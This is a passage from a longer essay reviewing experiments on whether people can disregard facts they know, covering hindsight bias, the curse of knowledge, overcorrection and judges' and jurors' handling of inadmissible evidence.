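The extra weight lasted for at least 20 choices after the message disappeared, much longer than the fraction of a second that a captured glance lasts. But a message about a different item eliminated it. In this setting, people seem to give most weight to the item they heard about last, so someone who controls the order of messages could move their attention from item to item.

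One objection is that participants took the messages as hints despite the warning. Another is that they guessed what Conlon hoped to find and acted accordingly. He replies that they would have had to guess a complicated pattern, including the return to normal once a new message appeared. He also cites research in which experimenters openly asked people to change their behavior as a favor and got only small changes. These are good reasons to doubt that either explanation accounts for the whole effect, although Conlon accepts that he cannot completely rule out the second.

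At the end, Conlon asked the 590 participants to describe how they had made their choices. About two-thirds wrote that they had tried to add up the values, and over 40 percent said they were estimating or guessing. Only seven mentioned the messages. The answers were short, with a median of 18 words, so some participants may have noticed that the messages influenced them and not thought it worth reporting. But if most were unaware of the influence, they had no reason to adjust for it.

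## Judgment experiments: knowing which facts to discount, and by how much

Even if one of Conlon's participants had noticed that the messages were influencing them, undoing the influence would have required knowing how much weight they would have given each item if no message had appeared. To test whether people can make such estimates, researchers have given them a fact and asked them to judge as if they did not know it.

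### Guessing what less informed people think

Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber (1989), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings*, gave 51 business students reports on eight real companies and asked them to predict each company's 1980 earnings per share. Two months later, other students read the same reports with the actual 1980 figure filled in and earned money by guessing the first group's average prediction.

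A student who could ignore the 1980 figure would have guessed as well as someone who had never seen it. Instead, the guesses tended to fall between the first group's prediction and the true figure. Camerer and colleagues describe this with a weight, w:

guess = w × (true figure) + (1 − w) × (first group's prediction)

Someone who ignores the true figure has a w of 0, and someone who assumes that everybody knows it has a w of 1. Suppose a report leads readers to predict $2.00 and the true figure is $3.00. A student with a w of 0.4 guesses that the readers predicted $2.40. Some of the students also traded an asset that paid whatever the first group had predicted. In this example it would have paid $2.00, so anyone who bought it for $2.40 would have lost 40 cents.

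Two other groups guessed the first group's predictions without seeing the 1980 figure, and their guesses were not biased in either direction. So the error came from the extra fact, not from a general difficulty in predicting other people.

One of the reports, on the chemicals company Diamond Shamrock, suggests how this happens. The company earned $3.37 a share in 1979, and the report mentioned that an acquisition had lowered that figure by about 30 cents and would matter less in 1980. The company earned $3.66 in 1980. To a reader who knows the 1980 figure, the 30 cents stands out only because it accounts for the rise, but they may expect any careful reader to add it back. That reader has to set aside the $3.66 and also stop seeing the 30 cents as important.

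Camerer and colleagues tested three things that economists might expect to remove the bias. Paying a dollar for each accurate guess did not remove it. Feedback did not either, since 13 students who learned the right answer after every guess were about as biased as 19 who did not. Trading in a market reduced the bias, and afterward students were about half as biased as those who had guessed alone. The less biased traders seemed to know they were less biased and made slightly more than their share of the bids and offers, which may have corrected the others. The comparison between traders and lone guessers is rough because the two groups came from different universities and earned different amounts for accuracy.

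The curse of knowledge can also help other people. Camerer and colleagues point out that the seller of a faulty car may lower the price because they overestimate how much buyers suspect. The seller loses money and the buyer pays something closer to what the car is worth.

### Recovering one's own earlier view

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had already found a similar failure when people try to judge what they would have thought without knowing the outcome, in a 1975 paper later reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003). He gave students short accounts of events, such as the 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. Students who first read that a particular outcome had happened rated it 10.8 percentage points more likely, on average, than students who did not know the ending. This tendency to see an event as more predictable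 after learning that it happened is called hindsight bias.

Some of that increase could be reasonable, because learning who won a war teaches a reader something about the two armies. Fischhoff therefore asked another 80 students to answer as they would have if they had not known the outcome. They still rated it 9.2 points more likely. A third group guessed how students who did not know the outcome would answer, and their estimates were 8.7 points higher. Neither instruction reduced the original increase by more than chance could explain.

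Knowing the ending also changed how students read the rest of the story. They rated the importance of one detail, that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses, on a seven-point scale. Students who knew no outcome gave it 4.28, those who believed the British had won gave it 5.78, and those who believed the Gurkhas had won gave it 4.11. As with the 30 cents at Diamond Shamrock, one piece of information affected how people saw the rest.

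Fischhoff told each group a different ending, so most of the endings were false. His experiments therefore measure how well people set aside something they believe, whether or not it is true.

FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one successful replication of this work and two failures. Using 890 people, Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment in which students answered as if they did not know the outcome, and found a medium-sized effect. Pinto (2024) found no significant difference between judgments made with and without the outcome, and Seda and colleagues (2025) concluded that the original result replicates poorly. The successful replication was large, so the effect is probably real, but its size in other settings may differ from the 9 or 10 points Fischhoff found.

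### Paying for information that hurts

The students in these experiments could not choose what they learned. Someone who knew that a fact would distort their judgment could refuse to hear it, as Neth recommends for people who doubt their own updating. Loewenstein and colleagues tested whether people recognize when they should refuse information.

In their first experiment, 14 students tried to solve a puzzle that required a flash of insight, and 99 others predicted how long one of these solvers would take, up to 600 seconds. A predictor earned one cent for every second they predicted, but nothing if the solver finished sooner. The payments imitate the incentives of a firm deciding how long to refine an invention when a rival may bring out the same thing first.

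About half of the predictors knew the puzzle's solution. They predicted that solvers would take 216 seconds on average, while the predictors who did not know it predicted 281. The solvers actually spent 422 seconds, and eight of them never finished. The informed predictors earned $1.46 on average and the uninformed ones $1.77. The evidence that knowing the solution affected earnings (p = 0.07) is weaker than the evidence that it affected predictions (p = 0.03).

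Another 53 students had to tie their own pay to either an informed or an uninformed predictor, and 33 chose an informed one. The students also estimated that informed predictors would earn 65 cents more than uninformed ones, when they actually earned 31 cents less. The majority of 33 out of 53 could easily be due to chance, but the gap between the estimates was larger than chance would explain. The students who chose informed predictors earned much less than the others, partly because of which solver and predictor they happened to draw. When Loewenstein and colleagues simulated other possible pairings, those students earned less in about three-quarters of them.

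In a second experiment, 66 students watched three short clips, each flickering between two almost identical pictures. In one pair, a helicopter's shadow appeared in only one picture. Such differences are hard to find but obvious once someone points them out. The students predicted what percentage of uninformed classmates would spot the difference, and earned $10 for a guess within 2 points of the truth and $5 for one within 5 points. The true figure was about 20 percent.

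| What the student knew | Average prediction | Average earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Not told the difference | 30% | $1.21 |
| Told the difference | 58% | $0.45 |
| Could pay $0.50 to learn it, and declined | 35% | $1.49 |
| Could pay $0.50 to learn it, and did | 55% | $0.00 |

Nineteen of the 66 students, or 29 percent, gave up 50 cents to open an envelope that contained the answer, and none of them earned anything from their predictions. Curiosity is an unlikely explanation, because the experimenters had promised to reveal every answer at the end. Loewenstein and colleagues acknowledge that students may have taken the price as a sign that the envelope was worth having.

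Only 1 student in 21 bought the answer when this choice came first, compared with 40 percent of those who had already made a prediction for at least one other clip. The students had received no feedback by then, so a little experience with the task may have made the answer seem more useful than it was.

The fact can do this damage even when people discover it themselves. Thirteen of the uninformed students found the difference on their own, and they predicted that 63 percent of their classmates would too. Those who failed to find it predicted 22 percent, which was almost exactly right.

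In a third experiment, 59 students chose repeatedly between the recorded guesses of informed and uninformed people from the flickering-picture task, and received whatever the chosen guess had earned. Informed guesses earned 40 cents on average, before a 10-cent fee for choosing one, while uninformed guesses earned $1.17. The share of students who paid for an informed guess was 22 percent in the first round, 37 percent in the second, and 19 percent in the sixth and last. The decline came after Loewenstein and colleagues began showing students the true percentage once they had chosen. So feedback helped, but students who had often chosen informed guesses tended to keep doing so.

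These students learned to avoid informed guessers, but they did not learn to predict well while knowing the answer themselves. Camerer and colleagues' students had to do that, and feedback did not help them. Both results make sense if avoiding a fact is easier to learn than ignoring it.

Loewenstein and colleagues limit their claims to problems whose answers look obvious in retrospect. Knowing the answer to a trivia question often improves predictions about others, because a reader who finds the answer surprising can infer that few people will know it. The researchers also leave open whether extra information does any harm when nobody has to predict another person's performance. A bettor choosing a horse doesn't have to do that, but one who wants to disregard a remark has to predict what their own judgment would have been without it. Fischhoff's students did that about as badly as they predicted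 strangers.

### What it takes to remove an influence

In 1994 the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke called failures like these mental contamination. *Mental Contamination and the Debiasing Problem* (2012) gives their definition as unconscious or uncontrollable mental processing that leads to unwanted judgments, emotions or behavior. The paper's example is a lawyer, Ms. Green, who interviews a young Black attorney, finds him arrogant and argues against hiring him. Afterward she wonders whether his race affected her impression. She cannot check by introspection, because she knows her conclusion but not how she reached it.

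Wilson and Brekke argued that a person in her position can remove an unwanted influence only if several things are true at once:

- She notices that something may have influenced her. Ms. Green has got this far, but many people do not. *Sources of Mental Contamination* (2000) suggests that people are more likely to miss an influence when its source resembles the thing they are judging.
- She wants to correct it.
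- She knows which way it pushed her, and how far.
- She can adjust her judgment by that amount.

Each condition can fail separately. Most of Conlon's participants had probably not noticed an influence. The students who knew the difference between the pictures had good reason to correct their estimates, with up to $10 at stake, but they still overestimated their classmates by 38 points on average.

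Even a person who knows how much a fact influences their judgment may be unable to correct for it. They can try not to think of the fact, but *How to Think, Say, or Do Precisely the Worst Thing* (Wegner, 2009) explains why this can backfire. To avoid a thought, a person has to monitor for it, which usually works but makes the thought more likely under stress, time pressure or distraction. Slepian, Oikawa and Smyth (2014) cite a meta-analysis in which suppressed thoughts often came back after people stopped suppressing them, although suppression sometimes worked while it lasted. Someone may therefore be able to keep a fact out of mind when they have an hour to decide, but not when they have to decide during a busy week.

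### Correcting too little and too much

People who know about an influence do not always undercorrect for it. Econlib (2010), an economics website, quotes Wilson and Brekke's survey of studies that warned people about biasing information. The warning removed the bias in some studies, while in others people adjusted too little, too much, or not at all.

*Awareness of the influence as a determinant of assimilation versus contrast* (Strack, Schwarz and colleagues, 1993) reports an experiment with 83 students that produced both the bias and the overcorrection. The students first took what seemed to be a hearing test, in which they classified tones as high or low and wrote down the word that came before each tone. For half the students, some of these words meant "friendly" or "helpful"; for the other half, some meant "dishonest". The students next searched a list for numbers divisible by seven.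 They then heard about Thomas, a research assistant who gave exam questions to a friend afraid of failing, and rated him. Thomas's act was both helpful and dishonest, so the earlier words could make the ratings more or less favorable.

Just before the story, half of the students in each group answered questions about the tones and words, which reminded them of that task. Among the other students, those who had written down the friendly words liked Thomas more. Among the reminded students, the pattern reversed. Strack and colleagues had not predicted this, and they think the reminder led students to see the words as a possible influence and to adjust their ratings too far the other way.

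Strack and colleagues distinguish two ways to correct a judgment. A person can recompute it from other information, but only if there is enough information that the influence has not affected. Otherwise they can adjust the answer they already have, which requires knowing the direction and strength of the influence. Strack and colleagues expect adjustment to leave the person's underlying impression unchanged, so the influence still shows up in related judgments that the person did not think to adjust.

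The experiment had about 20 students per condition, and it used a set of words to influence them rather than a fact about Thomas. Later attempts to repeat well-known experiments with primed words have often found little or no effect. On its own, this experiment is only a reason to look for overcorrection elsewhere.

Petty, Wegener and White (1998), in *Flexible Correction Processes in Social Judgment*, found overcorrection with material that resembled everyday persuasion. Students at Ohio State University read a proposal that seniors should pass a general exam before graduating. In an earlier interview, the speaker had either praised Ohio State's students over those of its rival, the University of Michigan, or done the reverse. His opinion of the students had no bearing on whether the exam was a good idea, but students who read the flattering interview liked the proposal somewhat more. Students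 who were told not to let their feelings about the speaker affect their judgment liked the proposal slightly more when the speaker had favored Michigan's students.

For each experiment, the table shows the average rating after friendly words or a likable speaker, minus the average after dishonest words or a dislikable speaker. Neither the words nor the speaker's manners should have affected the ratings, so a perfect correction would give a gap of zero.

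| Judgment | Gap with no prompt | Gap after a reminder or instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Strack and colleagues: how likable Thomas is (9-point scale) | 1.15 | −1.35 |
| Strack and colleagues: helpful or dishonest (9-point scale) | 1.55 | −1.26 |
| Strack and colleagues: written descriptions (5-point scale) | 1.02 | −0.02 |
| Petty and colleagues, first experiment: support for the exam (standardized) | 0.53 | −0.30 |
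| Petty and colleagues, second experiment: support for the exam (sum of four scales) | 3.36 | −2.35 |

Only the written descriptions of Thomas came out close to zero. A correction makes a judgment more accurate if it goes in the right direction and is less than twice as large as the error. In the first row, the reminder moved the gap by 2.50 when the error was 1.15, so these students would have been slightly more accurate without it.

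Petty and colleagues explain such results with the flexible correction model, which Duane Wegener and Richard Petty had developed a few years earlier. Its conditions for correction are close to those of Wilson and Brekke. A person must look for biases, find one, have a theory about its direction and size, and be willing and able to act on it. In this model, people correct for the bias they believe they have. If their theory exaggerates the bias, they overcorrect. If they have the direction wrong, they make the bias worse. If they were not biased to begin with, the correction makes them so.

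Petty and colleagues tested the last of these predictions in their second experiment. Some students read that the exam might begin the following year, which gave them a reason to think hard about the arguments. Without an instruction to correct, the speaker's manners made almost no difference to these students. The gap was 0.57 for them and 6.14 for students who had less reason to care and a seven-digit number to remember. The instruction moved both groups in much the same way, and the attentive students ended up favoring the rude speaker's proposal. The experiment had only 56 students, seven in each condition, and the contrast between attentive and inattentive students could be due to chance (p < 0.09).

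People can also lose the willingness to correct. Midway through this experiment, Michigan's football team beat a previously undefeated Ohio State for the second year running. Petty and colleagues analyzed the later sessions separately and found that students no longer reported trying to set aside their feelings about the speaker, and that the instruction had no effect on them. When people think their dislike is justified, asking them to ignore it may have no effect.

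Under- and overcorrection can cancel out in the average belief and still lose people money. Econlib suggests that economists might take a mixture of the two as evidence of rationality, presumably because the mistakes cancel out. In the earlier race, for example, a horse needs a two in three chance of winning to be worth backing, and the favored horse has a 60 percent chance. Suppose half of the listeners correct too much and end up at 50 percent, while the other half correct too little and end up at 70, so the average belief is right. Those at 70 percent bet and lose an average of 20 cents a race, while the others don't bet. Averaged over all the listeners, hearing the report loses them 10 cents a race.

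### Whether people must take a fact in to discount it

These experiments bear on two reasons why ignoring a fact seems hard in principle. A person usually has to understand a fact before discounting it, and how much they should discount it depends on what they would have thought without it.

The claim about understanding has clear exceptions, because people can turn down a fact based on its kind, as 47 students did when they left the envelope sealed. But they need a description of the fact in advance, and they need to know whether facts of that kind will help. Whether an answer helps someone predict others depends on whether the question was trivia or a puzzle that looks easy afterward, and most of the students who picked a predictor in Loewenstein and colleagues' first experiment seem to have guessed wrong. When a remark comes up unannounced in conversation, people read or hear it and find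 out that it is useless at almost the same time.

The claim about size is too strong as it stands. Someone who knew how biased they were would not need to imagine being ignorant, because they could do the arithmetic. Take the student who guessed $2.40 when the true figure was $3.00 and w was 0.4. Turning Camerer and colleagues' formula around gives the first group's prediction:

(2.40 − 0.4 × 3.00) / (1 − 0.4) = $2.00

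This student has recovered the right answer without returning to their earlier state of mind. An inexact estimate of w can still help. If they think w is 0.2, the same calculation gives $2.25, which is closer to the right answer than $2.40. If they think it is 0.6, the calculation gives $1.50, which is off by 50 cents, more than their original error of 40 cents.

So a person can correct usefully with a rough idea of their own bias, but the experiments show that even a rough idea is hard to get. A record of past errors would provide one, but Camerer and colleagues' students did not guess better after feedback on eight companies. Knowing the average bias would not help everyone either. In the flickering-picture task, informed students guessed 28 points higher on average than uninformed ones, so subtracting 28 from each informed guess would make the two averages equal. But the informed guesses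 varied so widely that this would push many of them below the true figure and some below zero. A person also needs to know whether they have been influenced at all, because any correction makes a sound judgment worse.

Someone who cannot tell how much to discount a fact can ask a person who doesn't know it. Students who had not seen the difference between the pictures guessed their classmates' success rate almost perfectly, so anyone who knew the difference could have done well by asking one of them. A written record of one's own earlier judgment can also help, and memory is a poor substitute for it. Fischhoff describes a study with Ruth Beyth in which students estimated the chances of various events before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972. When the students tried to recall their estimates weeks or months later, they remembered giving higher probabilities than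 their written answers showed to the events they believed had happened.

All of these remedies depend on something outside the person's present judgment, such as a record, a note or an uninformed colleague. The argument therefore holds for someone who learns a new fact and has none of these. People are in that position in many ordinary decisions, and in most conversations where someone is trying to persuade them.

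### Ignoring everything from one source

A listener could avoid these difficulties by following a blunter rule and ignoring everything a particular source says. They would only need to know who is speaking, without having to understand each fact, recognize the harmful ones or work out a discount. People treat spam and door-to-door salespeople this way, and a warning about an AI system that argues for a position encourages the same response.

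The rule also discards any useful facts the source supplies. We can calculate this loss for the horse race, in which a bet wins $1 or loses $2.

Suppose a stable hand makes 100 true remarks over a season, each before a different race. Some are weather reports, which the listener uses correctly and which are worth 25 cents each. The rest are irrelevant, like the remark about the horse with a champion's name. The listener acts on one in five of these, so they cost an average of 10 cents each.

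| Weather reports per 100 remarks | Gain given up by ignoring the source | Loss avoided by ignoring the source | Net effect of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $2.50 | $9.00 | +$6.50 |
| 40 | $10.00 | $6.00 | −$4.00 |
| 70 | $17.50 | $3.00 | −$14.50 |

The rule leaves the listener better off only if fewer than about 29 percent of the remarks are useful. With 40 weather reports in 100 remarks, the listener gives up $10 of useful information to avoid $6 of harm, even though most of the remarks are harmful. The threshold rises if the listener makes mistakes with useful facts too. If they back the wrong horse after one weather report in ten, each report is worth only 10 cents, and the rule helps whenever fewer than half of the remarks are useful.

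These figures assume that the listener never hears the remarks. A listener who hears everything and then tries to disregard it, as a judge may ask jurors to do, needs the ability that the experiments call into question. Suppose the listener fails one time in five, with weather reports and irrelevant remarks alike. In the middle row of the table, they gain $2 from the reports they fail to disregard and lose $6 on the irrelevant remarks. They end the season $4 down, compared with $0 for someone who never listened and $4 up for someone who listened to everything and tried to disregard only the irrelevant remarks. A source-based rule therefore works best when the listener avoids hearing the source at all, by refusing the call or blocking the sender.

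Refusing to listen may not keep a fact out either, because facts travel from one person to another and people forget where they heard them. Strack and colleagues recount an experiment by the psychologist Larry Jacoby and others, in which people who had read a list of names that were not famous were later more likely to judge those names famous, presumably because they felt familiar. The error became less common when the experimenters first asked people whether they recognized the names from the list. The listener could hear the stable hand's remark again from a friend, or recall it on race day without remembering who made it.

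A source who knows the listener follows such a rule can adapt to it. A stable hand who wants the listener to bet as often as possible would put 30 weather reports among each 100 remarks, just above the point where listening stops being worthwhile. The listener is still right to listen, but gains only 50 cents over a whole season, since the reports bring in $7.50 and the irrelevant remarks cost $7.00.

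Under a narrower rule, the listener would accept only the weather reports. This could recover the full value of the reports, but somebody has to sort the remarks before the listener hears them, and the stable hand has no reason to sort them honestly. A friend with no stake in the bets could do it. The friend would still have to hear every irrelevant remark, but this does no harm as long as the friend passes on only the weather reports.

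## Judges, jurors and forensic examiners asked to disregard what they know

When a witness says something that the rules of evidence keep from a jury, the judge usually tells the jurors to disregard it. American appeals courts presume that jurors can do this, but some judges have doubted it. In 1949 Justice Robert Jackson of the US Supreme Court called it a "naive assumption" that an instruction can undo the damage, and wrote that all practicing lawyers knew it to be fiction. To follow the instruction, jurors must work out what they would have concluded without the testimony, which is the kind of task Fischhoff's students failed.

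Courts expect judges to be better than jurors at disregarding evidence. In a trial without a jury, the judge rules on which evidence is admissible and then decides the case, and an appeals court presumes that the excluded evidence had no influence on the decision. Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski (2005), in *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?*, tested that presumption on working judges, whereas most other experiments use ordinary people acting as jurors.

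### What an instruction to disregard achieves

Steblay, Hosch and colleagues (2006), in *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence*, combined 175 statistical tests from 48 studies with 8,474 participants. Inadmissible evidence shifted verdicts toward the side it favored, and telling jurors to ignore it did not remove the effect. Steblay and colleagues concluded that the remaining effect was small but "quite robust" (quoted in Stetson University's *Pay No Attention to the Man Behind the Curtain*). The effect appeared whether the evidence favored the prosecution or the defense. When the evidence favored the prosecution, the instruction worked less well if the judge gave no reason or said that the evidence had been illegally obtained.

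Wistrich and colleagues describe an experiment by Saul Kassin and Samuel Sommers that shows how much the reason for disregarding evidence can matter. College students read about a man accused of murdering his estranged wife and a neighbor. The case against him was weak apart from a recorded phone call in which he incriminated himself.

| What the students learned about the recording | Share who found him guilty |
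|---|---|
| Nothing | 24% |
| The judge admitted it | 79% |
| The judge told them to disregard it because police had no warrant | 55% |
| The judge told them to disregard it because it was inaudible | 24% |

The recording raised the conviction rate by 55 percentage points. Telling students about the missing warrant removed 24 of those points, while telling them the recording was inaudible removed all 55. But students who were told that nobody could make out the words no longer had a fact to ignore, whereas those told about the warrant had to set aside something they still had good reason to believe. Discrediting a fact therefore doesn't help a person ignore harmful information that is true.

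Information may continue to influence people even after it has been discredited. In another experiment that Wistrich and colleagues describe, students heard a speaker make unflattering remarks about a teaching assistant, then rated how nice the assistant was on a scale from 1 to 10. Students who had not heard the remarks gave her 9.33, and those who had gave her 6.58. When the speaker added that she probably shouldn't have made the remarks, the rating was 6.71. When the speaker explained that she had been thinking of someone else, the rating was 8.09, still only about halfway back to 9.33.

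Telling jurors to disregard evidence can also increase its effect. In a study from the 1950s, mock juries awarded an injured passenger an average of $33,000 if the driver had no insurance and $37,000 if he was insured. Juries that heard about the insurance and were then told to disregard it awarded $46,000. The study had only 30 juries, so a few large awards could have produced the gap. In later studies, some instructions had no effect, some worked completely, and some made jurors more favorable to the side that had objected than if they had never heard the evidence.

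Wistrich and colleagues conclude that jurors are better at ignoring evidence when they don't need it to reach a sound decision, when it isn't vivid or emotional, and when they aren't busy with other mental work. In one study, an inadmissible recording influenced jurors only when the other evidence was weak.

### Unable or unwilling

A juror may be able to ignore a recording but choose not to. A juror who has heard a defendant admit to murder may think it wrong to acquit him because the police lacked a warrant. People also resist being told what to think. Wistrich and colleagues cite a study in which people who supported a position largely turned against it after being told they had no choice but to agree.

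Jurors' own accounts cannot show which explanation is right. In *Inadmissible evidence and juror verdicts*, Thompson, Fong and Rosenhan (1981) showed 288 mock jurors a videotaped trial and found that the jurors misjudged whether the inadmissible evidence had influenced them.

Engel, Golder and Rahal (2024), in *Who is Afraid of the Pink Elephant?*, offered some people money to set inadmissible evidence aside, and the result helps to separate the two explanations. They gave 1,432 Americans a deliberately ambiguous case of theft, or of theft and arson. Some participants also heard that the defendant had a criminal past, and others heard an illegally recorded phone call. Of those, some received one of four prompts:

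- a plain instruction to ignore the evidence
- advice to neutralize its influence, with a warning that this is difficult
- an explanation of why ignoring it matters for a fair trial
- a bonus for reaching the same verdict as most people who had never heard it

The recording had a strong effect on verdicts, which the prompts reduced but did not remove. People who were trying to earn the bonus had no reason to use the recording deliberately to reach a verdict they thought was just, so some of the remaining effect probably comes from being unable to ignore it. Camerer and colleagues' students likewise failed to guess what less informed people thought, even when accurate guesses earned them money.

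A defendant's criminal past never made a guilty verdict significantly more likely, although Engel and colleagues had expected a strong bias and repeated the test several times. Some of the repeats varied who mentioned the past crime, how closely it resembled the new one, and whether the defendant had been convicted of it or only suspected. An earlier crime is weaker evidence about a particular theft than the defendant's own words are, which may be why people found it easier to disregard.

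Sandberg, Neal and O'Hara (*Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?*, 2024) had more success combining methods. They gave mock jurors a reason to suspect the motives behind the evidence and a substantive reason to disregard it. They also asked the jurors to commit to disregarding such evidence and to advise future jurors on how to do it. The methods worked best together. In a second study of a hypothetical murder trial, the combination lowered conviction rates more than a judge's instruction did.

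The target is the conviction rate among jurors who never heard the evidence, and a prompt that pushes convictions below that rate has produced the kind of overcorrection that Petty and colleagues found. The method is also hard to use in court. Sandberg and colleagues note that a judge who casts suspicion on either side's motives invites an appeal, so the lawyers would have to do it, and many exclusions rest on procedure and give jurors no reason to doubt the evidence itself.

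### Seven cases for judges

Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski gave questionnaires to 265 judges at five conferences. Each judge read several short cases and decided them alone and anonymously. For most cases, one group read only the admissible evidence, and another group read the same evidence plus information they were legally required to ignore. Many judges in the second group first had to rule on whether the information was admissible. The table compares judges who never saw the information with judges who saw it and either excluded it or had been reminded that it did not count.

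| Case and information to ignore | Judges who had not seen it | Judges who had seen it |
|---|---|---|
| Lost arm: demand of $175,000 in settlement talks | $1,396,000 average award | $612,000 |
| Lost arm: demand of $10 million in settlement talks | $808,000 average award | $2,210,000 |
| Contract dispute: plaintiff's private talk with his lawyer | 56% found for the plaintiff | 29% |
| Sexual assault: complainant's sexual history | 49% convicted | 20% |
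| Injured arm: plaintiff's old fraud convictions | $778,000 average award | $685,000 |
| Drug sentence: facts the government had promised not to use | 78 months | 85.9 months |
| Car search: what the police found | 24% thought the search justified | 28% |
| Robbery: confession after police refused him a lawyer | 18% convicted | 21% |

In the case the judges read, a schoolteacher had lost an arm after being hit by a delivery company's truck. The company admitted fault, so the judges had only to set the damages. The two sides had tried and failed to settle just before trial, and the materials reminded judges that nothing said in those talks was admissible. A low settlement demand still lowered awards and a high one raised them, much as the number on a wheel of fortune shifted estimates of the number of African countries. A few very large awards exaggerate the averages, so the medians are more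 informative. The median award fell from $600,000 to $500,000 after the low demand, and rose from $700,000 to $1 million after the high one.

In the contract case, a consultant claimed that over breakfast a film studio had promised him a producer's credit. On tape, he told his lawyer that he had been nervous and had not asked for it. Of the 24 judges who ruled the tape privileged (protected as a confidential talk between lawyer and client), seven found for him, as did three of the 12 who allowed it as evidence. The tape seems to have influenced the judges about as much whether or not they excluded it.

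The result for the complainant's sexual history could partly reflect which judges chose to exclude it, since the comparison leaves out the 13 who admitted it and they may have already differed from the rest. But this cannot easily explain the whole gap. If seeing the history had no effect, about 24 of the 48 judges who saw it should have convicted. Even if those 24 included all 13 who admitted it, about 11 of the other 35, or roughly 30 percent, should have convicted, and only 20 percent did.

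The fraud convictions had the weakest effect. The most recent was 14 years old, and none was related to the machine that injured the plaintiff. The median award was $400,000 among judges who excluded the convictions and $500,000 among those who never saw them, a difference that chance could explain (p = 0.075).

The sentencing case involved few judges but gave a clear result. The defendant had helped prosecutors in return for a promise that they would not use what he told them. He then revealed that a 15-year-old girl had tried out the drugs he helped make. Of the 13 judges who refused to count this against him, only six gave him the minimum sentence of 78 months. Among 13 other judges who had not read about the girl, 12 gave the minimum and one went below it, though Wistrich and colleagues left that one out of the comparison. Sentencing guidelines limited the harm, because they gave judges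 who refused to count the girl's involvement a range of 78 to 97 months.

Wistrich and colleagues consider whether judges could have ignored the inadmissible information but chose not to, in order to reach results they thought just. That is plausible for the contract dispute, where the tape shows that the plaintiff's claim is false. It doesn't explain the effect of the settlement demands, since a judge with a view about what the teacher deserved would have no reason to give him less because he had asked for less. Some judges also seemed to doubt that they could ignore the information. Several wrote that they would withdraw from the contract case, and one added a box for this answer to the form and ticked it.

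### The two cases where judges did ignore the information

In the search case, a police officer outside a rock concert noticed a nervous man leave his car. When the officer later approached the car, he smelled what he thought was burnt methamphetamine. Some judges decided whether to grant a warrant to search the trunk. Others were told that the officer had already searched it and found ten pounds of methamphetamine and a gun used in a murder that evening, and they decided whether the search had been justified. The two groups gave almost the same answers, even though other studies had found hindsight bias in judges.

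In the robbery case, a man had confessed after police twice ignored his request for a lawyer. His written confession mentioned that he had thrown away the mask and gun outside the store, a detail the police had not told him. Of the 54 judges who read the confession, 53 excluded it, and they were hardly more likely to convict than judges who had never seen it.

These results are surprising but imprecise. For the robbery, they are compatible with anything from a 12-point fall in the conviction rate to an 18-point rise. But the confession came close to proving guilt, and judges who were free to use it would presumably have convicted nearly every time. Even an 18-point rise would therefore mean that the judges in the study mostly ignored it.

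Wistrich and colleagues consider several explanations. One is that both cases involve constitutional rights, but the researchers doubt that judges take a suspect's right to a lawyer more seriously than the privacy of a client's talks with one. Another is that judges are more careful when a higher court may check their work. Convictions and rulings on searches are often appealed, while appeals courts rarely overturn an award for pain or an acquittal. The researchers say testing this would take more data.

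They also suggest that judges may use a rule of thumb for searches, such as rejecting vague claims about the smell of drugs. A judge with such a rule would not need to imagine how the case looked before the search, because the rule gives the same answer whatever turned up in the trunk. The rule is in effect a decision made in advance, like the shopper's written note to buy one pound of grapes. For the confession, judges may instead have corrected for what they knew by demanding stronger proof than usual, and that correction would have been about the right size.

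Neither explanation shows that judges would do the same in a real trial. Acquitting an imaginary robber is easier than releasing a real one.

### When the excluded fact would improve the decision

Wistrich and colleagues observe that "Trials search for truth by excluding certain truths." Some rules of evidence are meant to make verdicts more accurate by keeping out facts that people are likely to misuse, a danger Bostrom calls a biasing hazard. Other rules serve other purposes, even if verdicts become less accurate. Attorney-client privilege lets people seek legal advice without fear, and excluding illegally obtained confessions and recordings discourages police from breaking the law.

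Someone who fails to ignore evidence of this second kind breaks the rule but may decide more accurately. Suppose the admissible evidence leaves a 40 percent chance that a defendant is guilty. The jury then hears a recorded admission of a kind that guilty people make ten times as often as innocent people. The odds of guilt rise from 2:3 to 20:3, a probability of 87 percent. A juror who tries to disregard the recording and ends up at 70 percent is closer to what all the evidence supports than one who returns to 40 percent.

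In both the contract case and the robbery, the law required judges to ignore what they knew. Judges influenced by the tape probably got the facts of the contract dispute right more often, while judges who ignored the confession probably acquitted a robber. The tape is therefore good evidence that free disposal fails, but poor evidence that true information harms the person who receives it.

The settlement demands are better evidence of harm to judges' decisions. The teacher's injuries were the same in every version, but the two demands moved awards in opposite directions, so at least one of them moved judges away from the right award, whatever it was. Wistrich and colleagues acknowledge that a judge might learn something from a real demand about how badly a plaintiff has suffered, but the demand might equally be a bargaining tactic.

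### Keeping evidence from the people who decide

Courts can also prevent the problem by keeping the evidence from jurors. Rule 403 of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets a judge exclude relevant evidence if dangers such as unfair prejudice or misleading the jury substantially outweigh its value as proof. Lawyers can ask for a ruling before trial. The judge must then make a prediction about the jurors much like the one Neth's listeners make about themselves.

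Suppose a piece of evidence would correct three verdicts in every 100 if jurors used it properly, and cause 12 wrong verdicts if they misused it. By the earlier break-even formula, admitting it improves accuracy only if the chance of misuse is below 3/(3 + 12), or one in five. Because the rule excludes evidence only when its danger substantially outweighs its value, a judge should admit the evidence even if the chance of misuse is slightly higher than one in five.

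Excluding the evidence gives up those three corrected verdicts, and judges have to guess how likely jurors are to misuse it. Engel and colleagues' results show that intuition about this can be badly wrong. US courts generally don't let the jury hear a defendant's criminal record as proof of guilt, while German prosecutors routinely read it out. If jurors give the record no weight, as in Engel and colleagues' experiments, hiding it doesn't protect the defendant and withholds little that the jury would have used.

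Rule 403 can keep prejudicial evidence from a jury, but in a trial without one, the judge has to look at the evidence to decide whether to exclude it. Wistrich and colleagues therefore recommend that courts favor jury trials, and that a judge who oversees settlement talks not decide the same case. Two judges could share each case, with one handling the settlement talks and disputes over documents and the other deciding the outcome. The second judge would have to learn the case from the beginning, without the useful background the first had picked up.

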